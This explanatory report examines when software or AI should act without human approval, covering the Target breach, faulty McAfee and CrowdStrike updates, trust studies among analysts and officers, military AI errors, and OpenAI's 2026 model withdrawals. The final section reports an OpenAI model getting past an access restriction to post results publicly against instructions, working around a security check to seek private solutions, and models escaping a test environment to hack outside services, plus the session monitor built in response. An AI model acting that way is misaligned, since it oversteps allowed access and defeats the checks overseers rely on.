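In alert-only mode, security software reports a suspected attack and leaves the response to staff. In blocking mode, it responds by itself, for example by deleting a file, cutting off network traffic or isolating a machine. Some organisations use separate products for the two jobs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) distinguishes security information and event management (SIEM) platforms, which collect and analyse logs from across a network, from security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platforms, which can also respond automatically. According to CyberMaterial's *New CISA SIEM and SOAR Cyber Guide Released*, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, advises organisations to set up a SIEM first, then configure the automated responses carefully and keep testing them so that they do not disrupt normal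 work.

Automatic blocking can disrupt ordinary work because attackers use the same programs, email and web connections as the staff, and software that can block an attacker can also block an employee. A false alarm takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time, but wrongly deleting a file can stop everyone who needs it from working.

The earlier calculation for system A compared software that acts with no software at all. Alert-only mode falls between the two, since staff can still stop a threat after the software reports it. Suppose that they stop a share, a, of the reported threats in time and never act on a false alarm. Automatic action is then better when

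precision > C ÷ ((1 − a) × V + C)

where V is again the benefit of stopping a threat and C the cost of a false action. On the earlier figures, system A stops threats worth 990 units in every 10,000 events, and its false actions lose about 100. If staff would stop half of those threats anyway, automatic mode adds only 495 units. If they would stop nine in ten, it adds 99 units and still loses about 100, so they have no reason to use it. Alert-only mode therefore suits a team that answers its alarms. The formula leaves out the time that staff spend doing so.

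### The alerts that Target did not act on

In late 2013, thieves stole about 40 million payment card numbers and up to 70 million other customer records from Target, an American retail chain. *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a report by the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff, reconstructs the attack. The academic paper *Breaking the Target* (2017) adds the date the thieves began collecting card data.

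| Date in 2013 | What the attackers did | What Target and its software did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | They entered the network, reportedly with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor. | – |
| 15–28 November | They tested card-stealing malware on a few tills, and began collecting card data on the 27th. | Symantec antivirus software detected malicious activity on a server around the 28th. |
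| 30 November | They had infected most of the tills. They installed a program on the same server to move the stolen data out. | A detection tool made by the company FireEye raised alerts. |
| 2–3 December | They updated the program twice and began sending data out. | FireEye's tool raised more alerts. |
| 12 December | They were still sending data out. | The US Justice Department warned Target of suspicious card activity. |
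| 15 December | They lost their foothold in the network. | Target removed most of the malware. |

FireEye's tool could automatically delete malware it detected. Two people who audited the tool's performance after the breach told Bloomberg Businessweek that Target's security team had turned that function off, according to MPR News' *How Target blew the data breach* (2014). The Senate staff repeat the claim but cite the same Businessweek article, so they do not confirm it independently.

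The evidence about the alerts is stronger because Target confirmed part of it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Target knew of data breach Nov. 30, but declined to act* reports that a team in Bangalore received the alerts and passed them to headquarters in Minneapolis. A Target spokeswoman said that staff had evaluated a small amount of the intruders' activity and decided that it did not need immediate follow-up. By this account, staff looked at the alerts but misjudged them.

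Businessweek claimed that automatic deletion could have stopped the breach without anyone doing anything. The Senate Commerce Committee's staff wrote more cautiously that it could potentially have blocked the effect of the program that moved the data out. The timing supports the staff's view, because the tool flagged that program on 30 November and data did not start leaving until 2 December. Deleting the program at once might have kept the card numbers inside Target's network.

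But deletion would have left the intruders with access to the network, and the malware on the tills would have kept copying card numbers unless another defence caught it. The intruders updated their program twice within days, and although FireEye's tool detected each version, it might eventually have missed one. It is also unclear how they reached the 70 million other records, and therefore whether deletion would have protected those. Target learned of the theft only when the Justice Department warned it about card activity, so if the software had deleted the program and nobody had investigated, the intruders might have had more time to try again.

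The Senate staff suggest that Target could also have required a second proof of identity from its contractors, separated its most sensitive systems from the rest of the network, and allowed its servers to send files only to approved addresses. Any of these measures might have stopped the attackers even with automatic deletion off.

### Why the deletion function was off

Businessweek suggested that Target's staff may not have trusted the software, though nobody from the team has confirmed this in the published accounts. Shane Shook and John Strand, two outside consultants with experience of FireEye's products, told Reuters that the vast majority of FireEye's customers turned automatic deletion off because it was known for mistaking harmless data for malware, which could halt a company's email and web traffic. Such a halt could be very expensive for a retailer in the weeks before Christmas.

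Edward Kiledjian, head of information security at the aircraft maker Bombardier Aerospace, also used FireEye's tool and did not find Target's setting unusual. He told Businessweek that security teams typically want "that last decision point" for themselves. He added that this puts pressure on them to find and clean infected machines quickly.

Target's team had about two days between the first FireEye alert and the first transfer of data, which was enough time to stop the theft if they had known which alert to act on. The alert carried only the generic name "malware.binary". Shook and Strand, consultants who did not work for Target, guessed that the company probably received hundreds like it every day. If there were 300 a day and each took ten minutes to check, the work would take 50 hours a day, or more than six full shifts. The retailer Neiman Marcus apparently failed to act on its alarms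 too. *Target ignored its own warning system* (Dissent, 2014), a post on a blog about data breaches, reports that staff there dismissed almost 60,000 alarms as false while intruders were in the network.

If most alarms are false, automatic deletion will often interrupt the business, and staff will stop investigating the reports. Turning deletion off avoids the interruptions, but staff will still ignore the reports. Employing analysts doesn't guarantee that a is high in the formula above. At Target, the analysts' response to these alerts did not stop the breach.

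### The virus update that removed a Windows file

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee gave its customers a reason to fear automatic action when it released a faulty update to its virus definitions, which the software uses to recognize malware. The update made the software misidentify svchost.exe, a file that Windows needs to run, as a virus called W32/Wecorl.a. *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), an alert from the US government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, reported the error on machines running Windows XP with Service Pack 3. When the software tried to clean the file, the machine stopped working properly. Microsoft (2010) warned that quarantining the file would make a machine restart repeatedly and possibly crash.

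Companies with centrally managed machines may have suffered most. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, McAfee's management tool appears to have spread the faulty definitions faster. The affected machines lost their network connections, so administrators could not use the same tool to repair them and presumably had to fix many by hand.

In alert-only mode, McAfee's software would have filled the administrators' screens with false reports but left the file in place. A narrower safeguard would have required approval before the software removed essential Windows files. Attackers could exploit that rule by disguising malware as one of those files, though staff would still receive a report.

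### The update that crashed eight million machines

On 19 July 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's security product Falcon made more than 8 million Windows machines restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. A programming error caused the restarts, not a misjudged file or an attack.

Falcon installs a program called a sensor on each machine. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor everything that happens and start early enough to catch malware that loads before other programs. A fault there can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike tests each new version of the sensor extensively, but to respond to new attack methods without changing the sensor's code, it also sends out smaller files, called Rapid Response Content, that specify suspicious behaviour for the existing sensor to detect.

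CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash through five steps:

1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a way to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. Its definition had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.
2. The mismatch did no harm at first. Early updates had a wildcard in the 21st field, meaning that anything would match, so the sensor never needed the missing value.
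3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two new sets of criteria, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field.
4. The program that checks such files before release assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values, and approved them.
5. The next time Windows reported activity of this kind, the sensor looked for the 21st value, read beyond the end of its list and crashed the machine.

Testing had missed the mismatch because all 12 of CrowdStrike's automated test cases for the new detection method had a wildcard in the 21st field. A separate stress test also passed. For the files of 19 July, the company relied on the checking program and did not first run them in a working sensor. Several earlier updates of the same type had caused no trouble, but none had used the 21st field, so they were little evidence that the next one would be safe.

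CrowdStrike also had not released the update in stages. If it had started with 1 percent of the machines that eventually failed, and stopped when they began to fail, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of more than 8 million. The fault would have been easy to notice, since one ordinary message from Windows was enough to trigger it.

An alert-only setting would probably not have helped. The sensor failed while it was comparing activity with the new criteria, before it reached the step where it would report or block anything. Customers who had turned off blocking as a precaution would have lost that protection and still had the outage.

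| | McAfee, 2010 | CrowdStrike, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The error | The software took a healthy Windows file for a virus. | The software tried to read a value that did not exist. |
| What disabled the machine | An automatic action against the file | A crash during detection |
| Would alert-only mode have prevented it? | Probably, because the file would have stayed in place. | Probably not, because detection itself caused the crash. |
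| Would a staged release have limited it? | Yes, if the first stage included machines with the affected version of Windows. | Yes, because the first machines to receive the update would have crashed. |

By 29 July, the number of Falcon's Windows sensors online was back to about 99 percent of its level the week before the update. CrowdStrike corrected the number of values, made the sensor check the length of its list before reading from it, and added tests that put a specific value in every field. It now sends new files to a small test group and then to successively larger groups of customers, pausing after each step to look for problems. The company also hired two outside firms to review its code and processes.

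Customers can now also choose when and where to install Rapid Response Content. A hospital could, for example, install each update on its office computers first and on its ward computers a day later. The delay protects the wards from a faulty update but leaves them without the newest detection rules for a day. Postponing updates for weeks is a milder form of disuse, because the software still runs but cannot recognise recent attacks.

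### How early mistakes affect analysts

Teams hesitate to let software act because they fear outages. Whether they use its reports well depends on the analysts who read them. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) studied how people's trust in an AI tool changed while they sorted simulated security alerts. Some alerts were clearly harmless, some clearly malicious, and others borderline or deliberately misleading. The tool recommended a priority for each alert and gave a short explanation. The researchers logged the participants' decisions, response times and disagreements with the tool, and occasionally asked them to explain their reasoning.

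Some participants accepted more and more of the recommendations, spent less time on them and described their decisions as "obvious". Others had seen a misleading recommendation early on and kept checking, often overruling the tool even after it began to handle alerts correctly. Both habits tended to last once formed. Serious failures were more likely than gradual improvement to change people's trust.

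Participants were also more likely to accept a recommendation in confident language than one with qualifications, whatever the quality of the alert behind it. Frequent high-confidence recommendations made them quicker to accept the tool's advice automatically. A supplier could therefore increase reliance on a tool without making it more accurate.

The finding about early errors fits the forecasting experiments, in which people turned against a model after seeing it fail, but the new evidence is weak. Malamas and Koutras write that all participants received the same alerts in the same order, so the researchers cannot have randomly given only some of them an early error. The sceptical participants may have noticed a mistake that others overlooked, or may have been more suspicious to begin with. The paper does not report the number of participants or any statistical tests, and some participants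 were not professional analysts.

If early errors do have a lasting effect, it matters whether a team first sets the software to block activity or only to report it. The software is likely to make the most mistakes in its first weeks, because nobody has yet adjusted it to the company's backups and other unusual but harmless activity. Starting in alert-only mode turns those mistakes into false reports rather than outages. The false reports could still make analysts sceptical, so the team would have to tell them that the trial period is for finding errors, and let them know when the errors have been fixed.

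### Explanations that analysts rarely opened

Showing analysts why a model has flagged a file may reduce their scepticism. Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States tried this in *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, with a team of 11 analysts who used an AI model to help identify malicious files in their real work. The researchers added a display that ranked the features that had pushed the model towards its verdict on each file. They then compared logs from the 36 days before the change with logs from the 43 days after it.

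The model triggered 2,834 alerts over the two periods, and the analysts selected 17 for deeper investigation. They opened the existing explanation in 2 of the 9 cases before the change, and the new one in 2 of the 8 cases after it. The new display did not improve the accuracy of their decisions, but an improvement would have been hard to detect in so few cases. Only one analyst completed the survey about trust.

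Nyre-Yu and colleagues concluded that they had been wrong to assume that understanding the model's reasoning would help analysts decide. The analysts had several detection tools, which often contradicted one another, and studying the reasoning of just one was inefficient. They could instead look at the suspicious file itself or use information already on their main screen. The explanations were in a separate program, under a menu that had to be expanded, and some analysts had missed the single day of training.

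The researchers also thought the analysts already trusted the model too much to question it, but the logs only partly support this. The analysts agreed with the model in 15 of the 16 investigated cases where it gave a definite verdict. However, in 11 of the 17 cases, they investigated even though the model had classified the file as harmless. They seem to have found the model's verdict useful without treating it as final.

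The 17 cases also do not show that the other 2,817 alerts were false, because part of the analysts' job was to recognise threats that automated systems had already dealt with. Existing tools automatically stopped easily detected malware and left the harder files to the analysts. The team thus used both automatic action and human judgement, each where it was likely to do better.

That division requires software that can distinguish easy cases from hard ones. Nyre-Yu and colleagues interviewed three people who maintained or supported the model, and all three said that the display lacked a measure of the model's confidence. Analysts could use such a measure to decide which verdicts to check, or a team could allow automatic action only above a certain confidence level. But the measure would have to be accurate, because participants in Malamas and Koutras's study were more inclined to follow confident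 advice even when they should not have.

### When attackers leave no time to decide

Target's staff had two days to respond, but later teams may have much less. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in September 2025 in which intruders used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to break into several networks with little human direction. The paper argues that defenders must now respond to attacks that move at the speed of software. In the formula, faster attacks lower a, the share of reported threats that staff can stop in time, which strengthens the case for automatic action.

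Dotterrer and colleagues at the US Army Cyber Institute write that AI agents for network defence are good at quick choices, such as which machine to contain or which firewall rule to change, but struggle with unfamiliar networks and with decisions that depend on context. A lone attacker can use automation with little preparation, while defenders have to connect it to their systems, test it and coordinate its use across an organisation. The researchers also describe a lack of trust between operators and AI agents. They base these conclusions on published research and three months of expert discussions, not on an experiment of their own.

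Steve Durbin, who heads the Information Security Forum, an association of large companies, argues in SecurityWeek's *Why We Can't Let AI Take the Wheel of Cyber Defense* that human approval should be the default for any AI that can act on a company's systems or data. But he accepts automated containment, which he says can be vital in the first seconds of an attack, provided that people can audit it and that it hands control to them when its confidence falls or the stakes are too high. His article is an opinion piece and gives no figures on how well such arrangements work. Shook and Strand's remarks from 2014 are two consultants' impressions of one product, so they can't be used to estimate how many organisations let software act without approval today.

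A team can use automatic mode for some machines and not others. Suppose that its staff stop half of the reported threats in time and that stopping a threat prevents 100 units of harm. If isolating a healthy laptop does 1 unit of harm, automatic isolation of laptops does more good than harm once precision exceeds about 2 percent. If isolating the order server by mistake does 50 units of harm, the software needs a precision of more than 50 percent to justify automatic isolation there. If attacks become so fast that staff can stop only one in ten, the threshold for the server falls to about 36 percent. Automatic mode would then be justified for the server even if only 40 percent of the software's alarms about it were right, although most of its actions there would be mistakes.

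## What makes soldiers and commanders accept or refuse AI tools?

A security team can usually change the settings of its own software, but in the armed forces one office buys a tool, another tests it, commanders order its use and soldiers have to work with it. Soldiers may leave a tool unused because they distrust it or because they never received a working version. Surveys can measure distrust, but they record only what people say they would do.

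### What officers say they would trust

Paul Lushenko, an army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, ran a survey experiment in October 2023 with nearly 100 senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. The US military will choose its future generals and admirals from such officers. In the experiment, described in *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), each officer read nine scenarios about a hypothetical war against an opponent of similar strength, in which US forces used a new AI-enhanced technology. After each scenario, the officer rated their trust in working with the technology from 1 (strongly distrust) to 5 (strongly trust).

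Lushenko randomly varied nine attributes of the technology, covering how forces used it, what it achieved and who oversaw it. This let him measure the effect of human supervision by comparing the average ratings of scenarios with and without it.

Officers trusted the technology more when forces used it for non-lethal work such as gathering intelligence, when people supervised it, and when it rarely misidentified targets. They also trusted it more when it protected civilians and friendly troops, contributed more to the mission, and complied with international law. Telling them that China or Russia was adopting similar technology did not make up for a lack of oversight. Lushenko writes that trust fell sharply for lethal systems that acted autonomously, but he shows the averages only in a chart.

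One officer wanted "precision above 95% accuracy" from strike systems with no human to hold accountable. If the officer meant precision, the share of strikes that hit hostile targets, a threshold of 95 percent makes sense when a wrong strike does 19 times as much harm as a correct one does good. Requiring 95 percent accuracy, the share of all judgments that are correct, would be a much weaker demand. If one vehicle in 100 is hostile, a system that correctly identifies 95 percent of hostile vehicles and 95 percent of harmless ones will be right in only about 16 percent of its strikes.

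Lushenko repeated the survey in November 2023 with nearly 500 cadets training to become officers. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with a less accurate system, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission. The two groups differ in rank and experience as well as age, so the comparison does not show that age caused the difference.

The officers were a convenience sample, and Lushenko does not claim that they represent the US military. The 800 or more ratings came from only about 100 officers, so they are less informative than ratings from 800 different officers would be. The experiment is good evidence of which attributes these officers cared about, but weak evidence of what they would do in a war, when they might have to choose between a system that lacks supervision or precision and no system at all.

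### How knowledge of AI affects trust

People can misjudge a tool by distrusting it or by relying on it too much. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* calls the second error automation bias. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn used a much larger experiment than Lushenko's to examine how both errors vary with people's knowledge of AI.

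Horowitz and Kahn gave an identification task to a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, with help from a human or AI decision aid. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and how competent the aid was said to be.

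If individuals follow the same path as they learn, a short course could turn a soldier who rejects AI into one who relies on it too much. But the experiment compared people who already had different levels of knowledge, rather than following people through training, and those groups may also differ in other ways, such as education. The participants were also members of the public, who had no commander and no unit depending on them. Horowitz (2026), writing about nuclear stability, suggests that automation bias may become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. That could be true in the long run even if a rapid rollout at first makes the bias more likely.

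### What units did with the tools they had

There are fewer records of use than surveys, but a few cases show what soldiers did when they could choose. Steckler's 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, draws on interviews and his own service as an Army aviation officer. Starting in 2014, the Army put Shadow surveillance drones and Apache attack helicopters under one command to fight together. Units began leaving the drones behind when they went to war. One company commander explained that they had more reliable and more lethal ways to watch the enemy.

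The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that an Apache could handle. Controlling it also gave busy helicopter crews more to do. A former Shadow operator told Steckler that infantry units, which had used the drone for limited surveillance, valued it, while aviation units saw it as "just a liability". The drone did not meet the aviation units' needs and they had a better alternative, so leaving it behind was a sound decision rather than disuse.

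The Army was slow to learn this and kept the programme until 2025. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron the top aviation battalion, partly because of its commitment to the pairing. According to Steckler, the Army rewarded officers who persisted and reported success, and gave junior leaders few ways to raise problems. Counting the units assigned to the programme would have shown wide adoption, even though crews did not want the drone.

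Distrust is a more plausible explanation in another of Steckler's cases. During fighting between the US Navy and Houthi forces in 2024, a warship's captain delayed an AI-based software update because of doubts about using it in combat. The account comes from one unnamed defence official. Steckler attributes the captain's doubts to a lack of doctrine and training. The delay may also have been prudent, because changing a ship's software during a fight is risky even if the new version is better.

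### Three explanations for slow adoption

Recent writers disagree about the main obstacle to operators accepting AI tools. Morgan Plummer, a former US defence official, argues that operators lack proof that the tools work in the field. His War on the Rocks article, *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted* (2025), contrasts three definitions of trustworthy AI. Engineers want technical assurance, such as resistance to tampering. Lawyers and compliance officers want explanations and a human in the decision. Operators want a tool that is reliable and easy to use in combat. Plummer thinks the Pentagon favours whatever is easiest to measure and defend in a review, and so produces tools that pass every test but go unused.

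Plummer wants operators' trust to become the decisive standard. He asks whether a system works with poor communications, reduces mental effort, fits into a command post without an engineer's help and fails gracefully. Congress would require an assessment of operators' trust before a system went into production. He also blames procurement, but mainly because it leaves operators out.

His questions are useful because the answers depend partly on the system itself. A test based only on operators' confidence would be less safe, because operators who trusted a bad system too much would approve it. On Lee and See's diagram, such a test would measure a point's height, which shows how much operators trust the system, but not its distance from the diagonal line, where trust matches the system's capabilities.

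Steckler puts more weight on organisations. He lists eight barriers: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. In his account, many tools never reach the soldiers who might distrust them. The Replicator programme of 2023, for instance, was meant to deliver thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025 but had delivered only hundreds by then. Two officials involved blamed bureaucracy. The programme had no budget line of its own and had to use the armed services' existing contracts.

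Steckler wants to keep some barriers. In May 2025, the Pentagon cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74 percent and its budget by 80 percent. Less testing may get a weapon to soldiers sooner, but it leaves them with less evidence that the weapon works. Steckler expects trust to ultimately determine how widely the military uses AI, so his explanation partly overlaps with Plummer's.

*AI and autonomy in contested operations*, an Atlantic Council report (Daniels, 2026), advises US forces to assume that jamming, cyberattacks and attacks on satellites will leave them with poor connections or none in most future operations. AI could help them keep operating, for example by tracking a target after losing contact with its operator. But Daniels argues that the technology has developed faster than the training, testing and rules about authority that soldiers need to trust it. He wants military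 education to produce "earned confidence rather than reflexive doubt". Companies including the defence contractor Leidos and the AI firm Primer AI supported the work, though the council says it keeps control of the report's conclusions.

### How to tell distrust from other causes

All three explanations could be true of different tools, or of the same tool at different stages. To tell them apart, researchers could follow one tool from purchase order to field use and count how many units drop out at each stage. The figures here are invented.

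| Stage | Units remaining | Likely reasons for the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The military orders the tool for them | 100 | – |
| They receive a version that works | 60 | Procurement, manufacturing, failed tests |
| They have the connections it needs | 45 | Jamming, poor networks |
| They complete the training | 30 | Too few courses, too little time |
| They use it when it could help | 24 | Distrust, or a better alternative |

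In this example, 76 units do not use the tool, but only six had everything they needed and still declined. Distrust at the last stage would explain at most 8 percent of the non-use. A survey might still find that most soldiers in all 100 units distrusted the tool, and readers might wrongly conclude that a campaign to build trust would get most of them to use it.

Distrust may also lead a commander never to schedule training on a tool, and the table would then list the unit as untrained without showing why. Researchers could test for this by offering ready-made courses to randomly chosen units. If use rose, a lack of time or training had been the obstacle. If commanders still declined the courses, distrust would be more likely. Showing some units the results of field tests, without changing the tool, would test Plummer's explanation. Giving other units a better connection would test Daniels's.

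Researchers would also need to know what soldiers used instead to tell whether a refusal was sound or came from distrust. Judged by what they used instead, the units that left their Shadows behind made a good choice. Steckler's interviews and cases establish that the barriers he describes exist, but they cannot show how much non-use each one causes.

### Maven and the tools that users wanted to keep

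The US military has adopted some AI tools very quickly. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps staff find and process targets, has mainly relied on computer vision (software that recognises objects in images) but now also includes large language models. According to Steckler, US forces used it in the 2026 war with Iran and struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

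An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps, said computer vision had raised the number of targets processed each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude had raised it to 5,000. These figures measure speed, not accuracy. If a person spent ten minutes checking each target, 1,000 targets would take about 21 eight-hour shifts and 5,000 would take about 104. Unless staffing grows as fast as the number of targets, each check has to get shorter.

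It is harder to tell how much Maven contributed to errors. A strike on a school in Minab killed more than 175 children and teachers, by Steckler's count, and the US military is investigating. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), a student opinion article, relays press reports on the case. According to the Washington Post, the school was on a US target list, and staff used Maven to suggest and rank targets, but nobody has established that Maven proposed the school. A former senior defence official told the newspaper that the school had probably been on target lists for years, and a preliminary Pentagon review pointed to an intelligence error about the location. The error may therefore have come from people, and Maven may only have helped pass it on faster.

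Some users also resisted losing an AI tool. After a dispute over safety guardrails, the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to reports relayed by Gupta, Pentagon users opposed phasing out the company's products and estimated that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. In March 2026, Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* reported that military planners were still using Anthropic's products, including in the Middle East.

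Users accepted the model, but that does not prove their trust was justified. They may have kept it because it worked well, or because replacing it would have disrupted their work during a war. The Pentagon and Anthropic were on opposite sides of the dispute, but both feared overreliance. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, worried that users might become too dependent on a single untrustworthy tool. An unnamed company official told Defense One that Anthropic's chief concern was that it had not validated the model for compiling target lists.

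### The chatbot and the Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes how an AI error nearly led to a military operation that spring. During the war with Iran, a report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

The error passed through several people. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, one of many summaries of CNN's story, gives the sequence:

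1. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.
4. The military prepared to intercept the ship.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely and discovered the error.

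Four of CNN's unnamed sources said the military had moved to intercept the ship, and two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Aircraft were already in the air. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Pentagon and the command in Hawaii that supplied the original intelligence did not respond to CNN's questions. The outlets that repeated the story did not independently confirm it.

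If the account is right, the analyst relied too much on the chatbot, and the report's readers mistakenly trusted a familiar kind of document. The readers apparently did not know that AI had helped to produce it, so they could not adjust their trust accordingly. Thorne, in *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust*, observes that people were involved throughout and passed the error along. He recommends labelling AI output and checking it against independent sources before anyone acts on it.

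A single near miss cannot show how common such errors are. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that one of CNN's sources said similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust AI without enough scrutiny. That fits the greater trust among Lushenko's cadets, but it is the impression of a few officials.

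### Does pressure to adopt cure disuse?

In January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to speed up the military's use of AI and offer it to about 3 million military and civilian personnel. According to department figures reported in TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*, more than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil, one of the department's AI services, within five months. They entered tens of millions of prompts, an average of roughly 15 to 75 each, so many were probably light users. The figures show that few obstacles kept people from trying the service, but not whether they checked its answers.

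Officials told CNN that rapid adoption of AI was putting analysts under pressure to produce intelligence faster. Time pressure can make people worse at checking an AI tool's output. Gupta cites University of Pennsylvania research in which people followed an AI assistant's wrong answers about three-quarters of the time. A 30-second time limit roughly tripled the odds that they would accept a wrong answer. The participants were ordinary users, and trained analysts might do better, although they also work under deadlines.

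Making AI more reliable may not solve this problem. In *From Reliability to Fit*, an Army War College commentary, Pfaff (2026) cites an argument by the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. Suppose a tool is wrong in 10 percent of cases and its users catch 90 percent of the errors, so 1 case in 100 goes wrong. If a better tool is wrong in only 2 percent of cases, but its users catch only 25 percent of the errors, 1.5 cases in 100 go wrong. More cases go wrong with the better tool only if its users catch fewer than half of its errors.

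Pfaff proposes judging whether people and AI together fit the situation they face. He asks whether they represent the relevant facts clearly, draw plausible conclusions, and revise those conclusions when conditions change. Commanders would repeat this assessment during operations. Pfaff considers it most important for questions whose answers nobody can check in advance, such as what an enemy intends. Reliability remains a reasonable standard for questions whose answers people can verify.

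The ship's cargo was a question of that verifiable kind. Officials found the error once they looked closely, so the military could have avoided it by checking earlier, without a new theory of trust. Pfaff's standard is also weak in such cases. He compares a military organisation to a predator, which only needs to catch enough prey to survive. That makes sense for decisions that a commander can repeat and correct, but one mistaken boarding might have started a war.

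Users may refuse a tool even under pressure to adopt it. The Army backed the Shadow programme for a decade, but crews still left the drones behind. The drone's faults were obvious to the crews because they slowed launches and created extra work. The analyst's chatbot, by contrast, saved work, and its error would have endangered the people boarding the ship. Users are therefore more likely to resist an order to adopt a tool that burdens them, and more likely to rely too heavily on one that saves them effort when its mistakes affect other people.

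## What do companies do when AI agents, or the checks on them, make mistakes?

Companies that build AI agents also use them, and when an agent does harm, they have to decide whether to keep it running. OpenAI stopped using or training some of its most capable models at least three times in 2026. Companies also put checks on their agents, such as prompts for a person to approve an action, but users can ignore these checks or switch them off.

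### The model that OpenAI withdrew from its staff

OpenAI's July 2026 report *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* explains why the company withdrew one model from internal use. The model could work on a problem by itself for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use inside the company and saw behaviour that its tests had not revealed. The model often kept trying when it reached a limit on what it could do, whereas earlier models usually gave up.

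In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only to an internal channel. It instead followed the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on, which asked for results on a public website, and got past a restriction on outside access to post there. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the problem it was meant to solve. When a security check stopped its first attempt, it worked around the check and told the user it was doing so.

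Many controls on AI assistants examine one action at a time, so they can miss an unacceptable sequence of steps that each look acceptable. After withdrawing the model, OpenAI built a monitor that follows an entire session. If the model seems to be getting round a limit, the monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false. OpenAI also turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and gave users a better view of what it had done.

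Staff could not use the model during the pause. The report does not say how long the pause lasted, how many people had been using the model or what work they had to put off, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how much disruption it caused.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI retested the model with the new safeguards in a small set of situations where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of its unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. One missed action was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on a machine, but the command timed out. If OpenAI took that outcome into account, the low rating partly reflects luck.

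Engineers had designed the safeguards in response to these incidents, so the replay is better evidence about familiar failures than about new ones. The report gives neither the number of situations nor the share of actions caught. If the model had misbehaved 20 times and the safeguards had caught 18, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share caught in similar situations would be about 68 to 99 percent. The model also may not have repeated its earlier behaviour, so some of the situations may not have tested the safeguards.

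OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access returned, but it could count only what its monitoring detected. It has not published the monitor's false-alarm rate. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt less, so false alarms were probably common enough to be a nuisance.

### The pauses of August and September

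In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). At the time, OpenAI did not monitor all the training and other work in which its models used tools.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case which could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it intended to release. When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

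OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. It estimated that ongoing monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models use. Staff also have to respond to the monitor's most serious alarms, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. A monitor that raises many false alarms could therefore halt a lot of harmless research.

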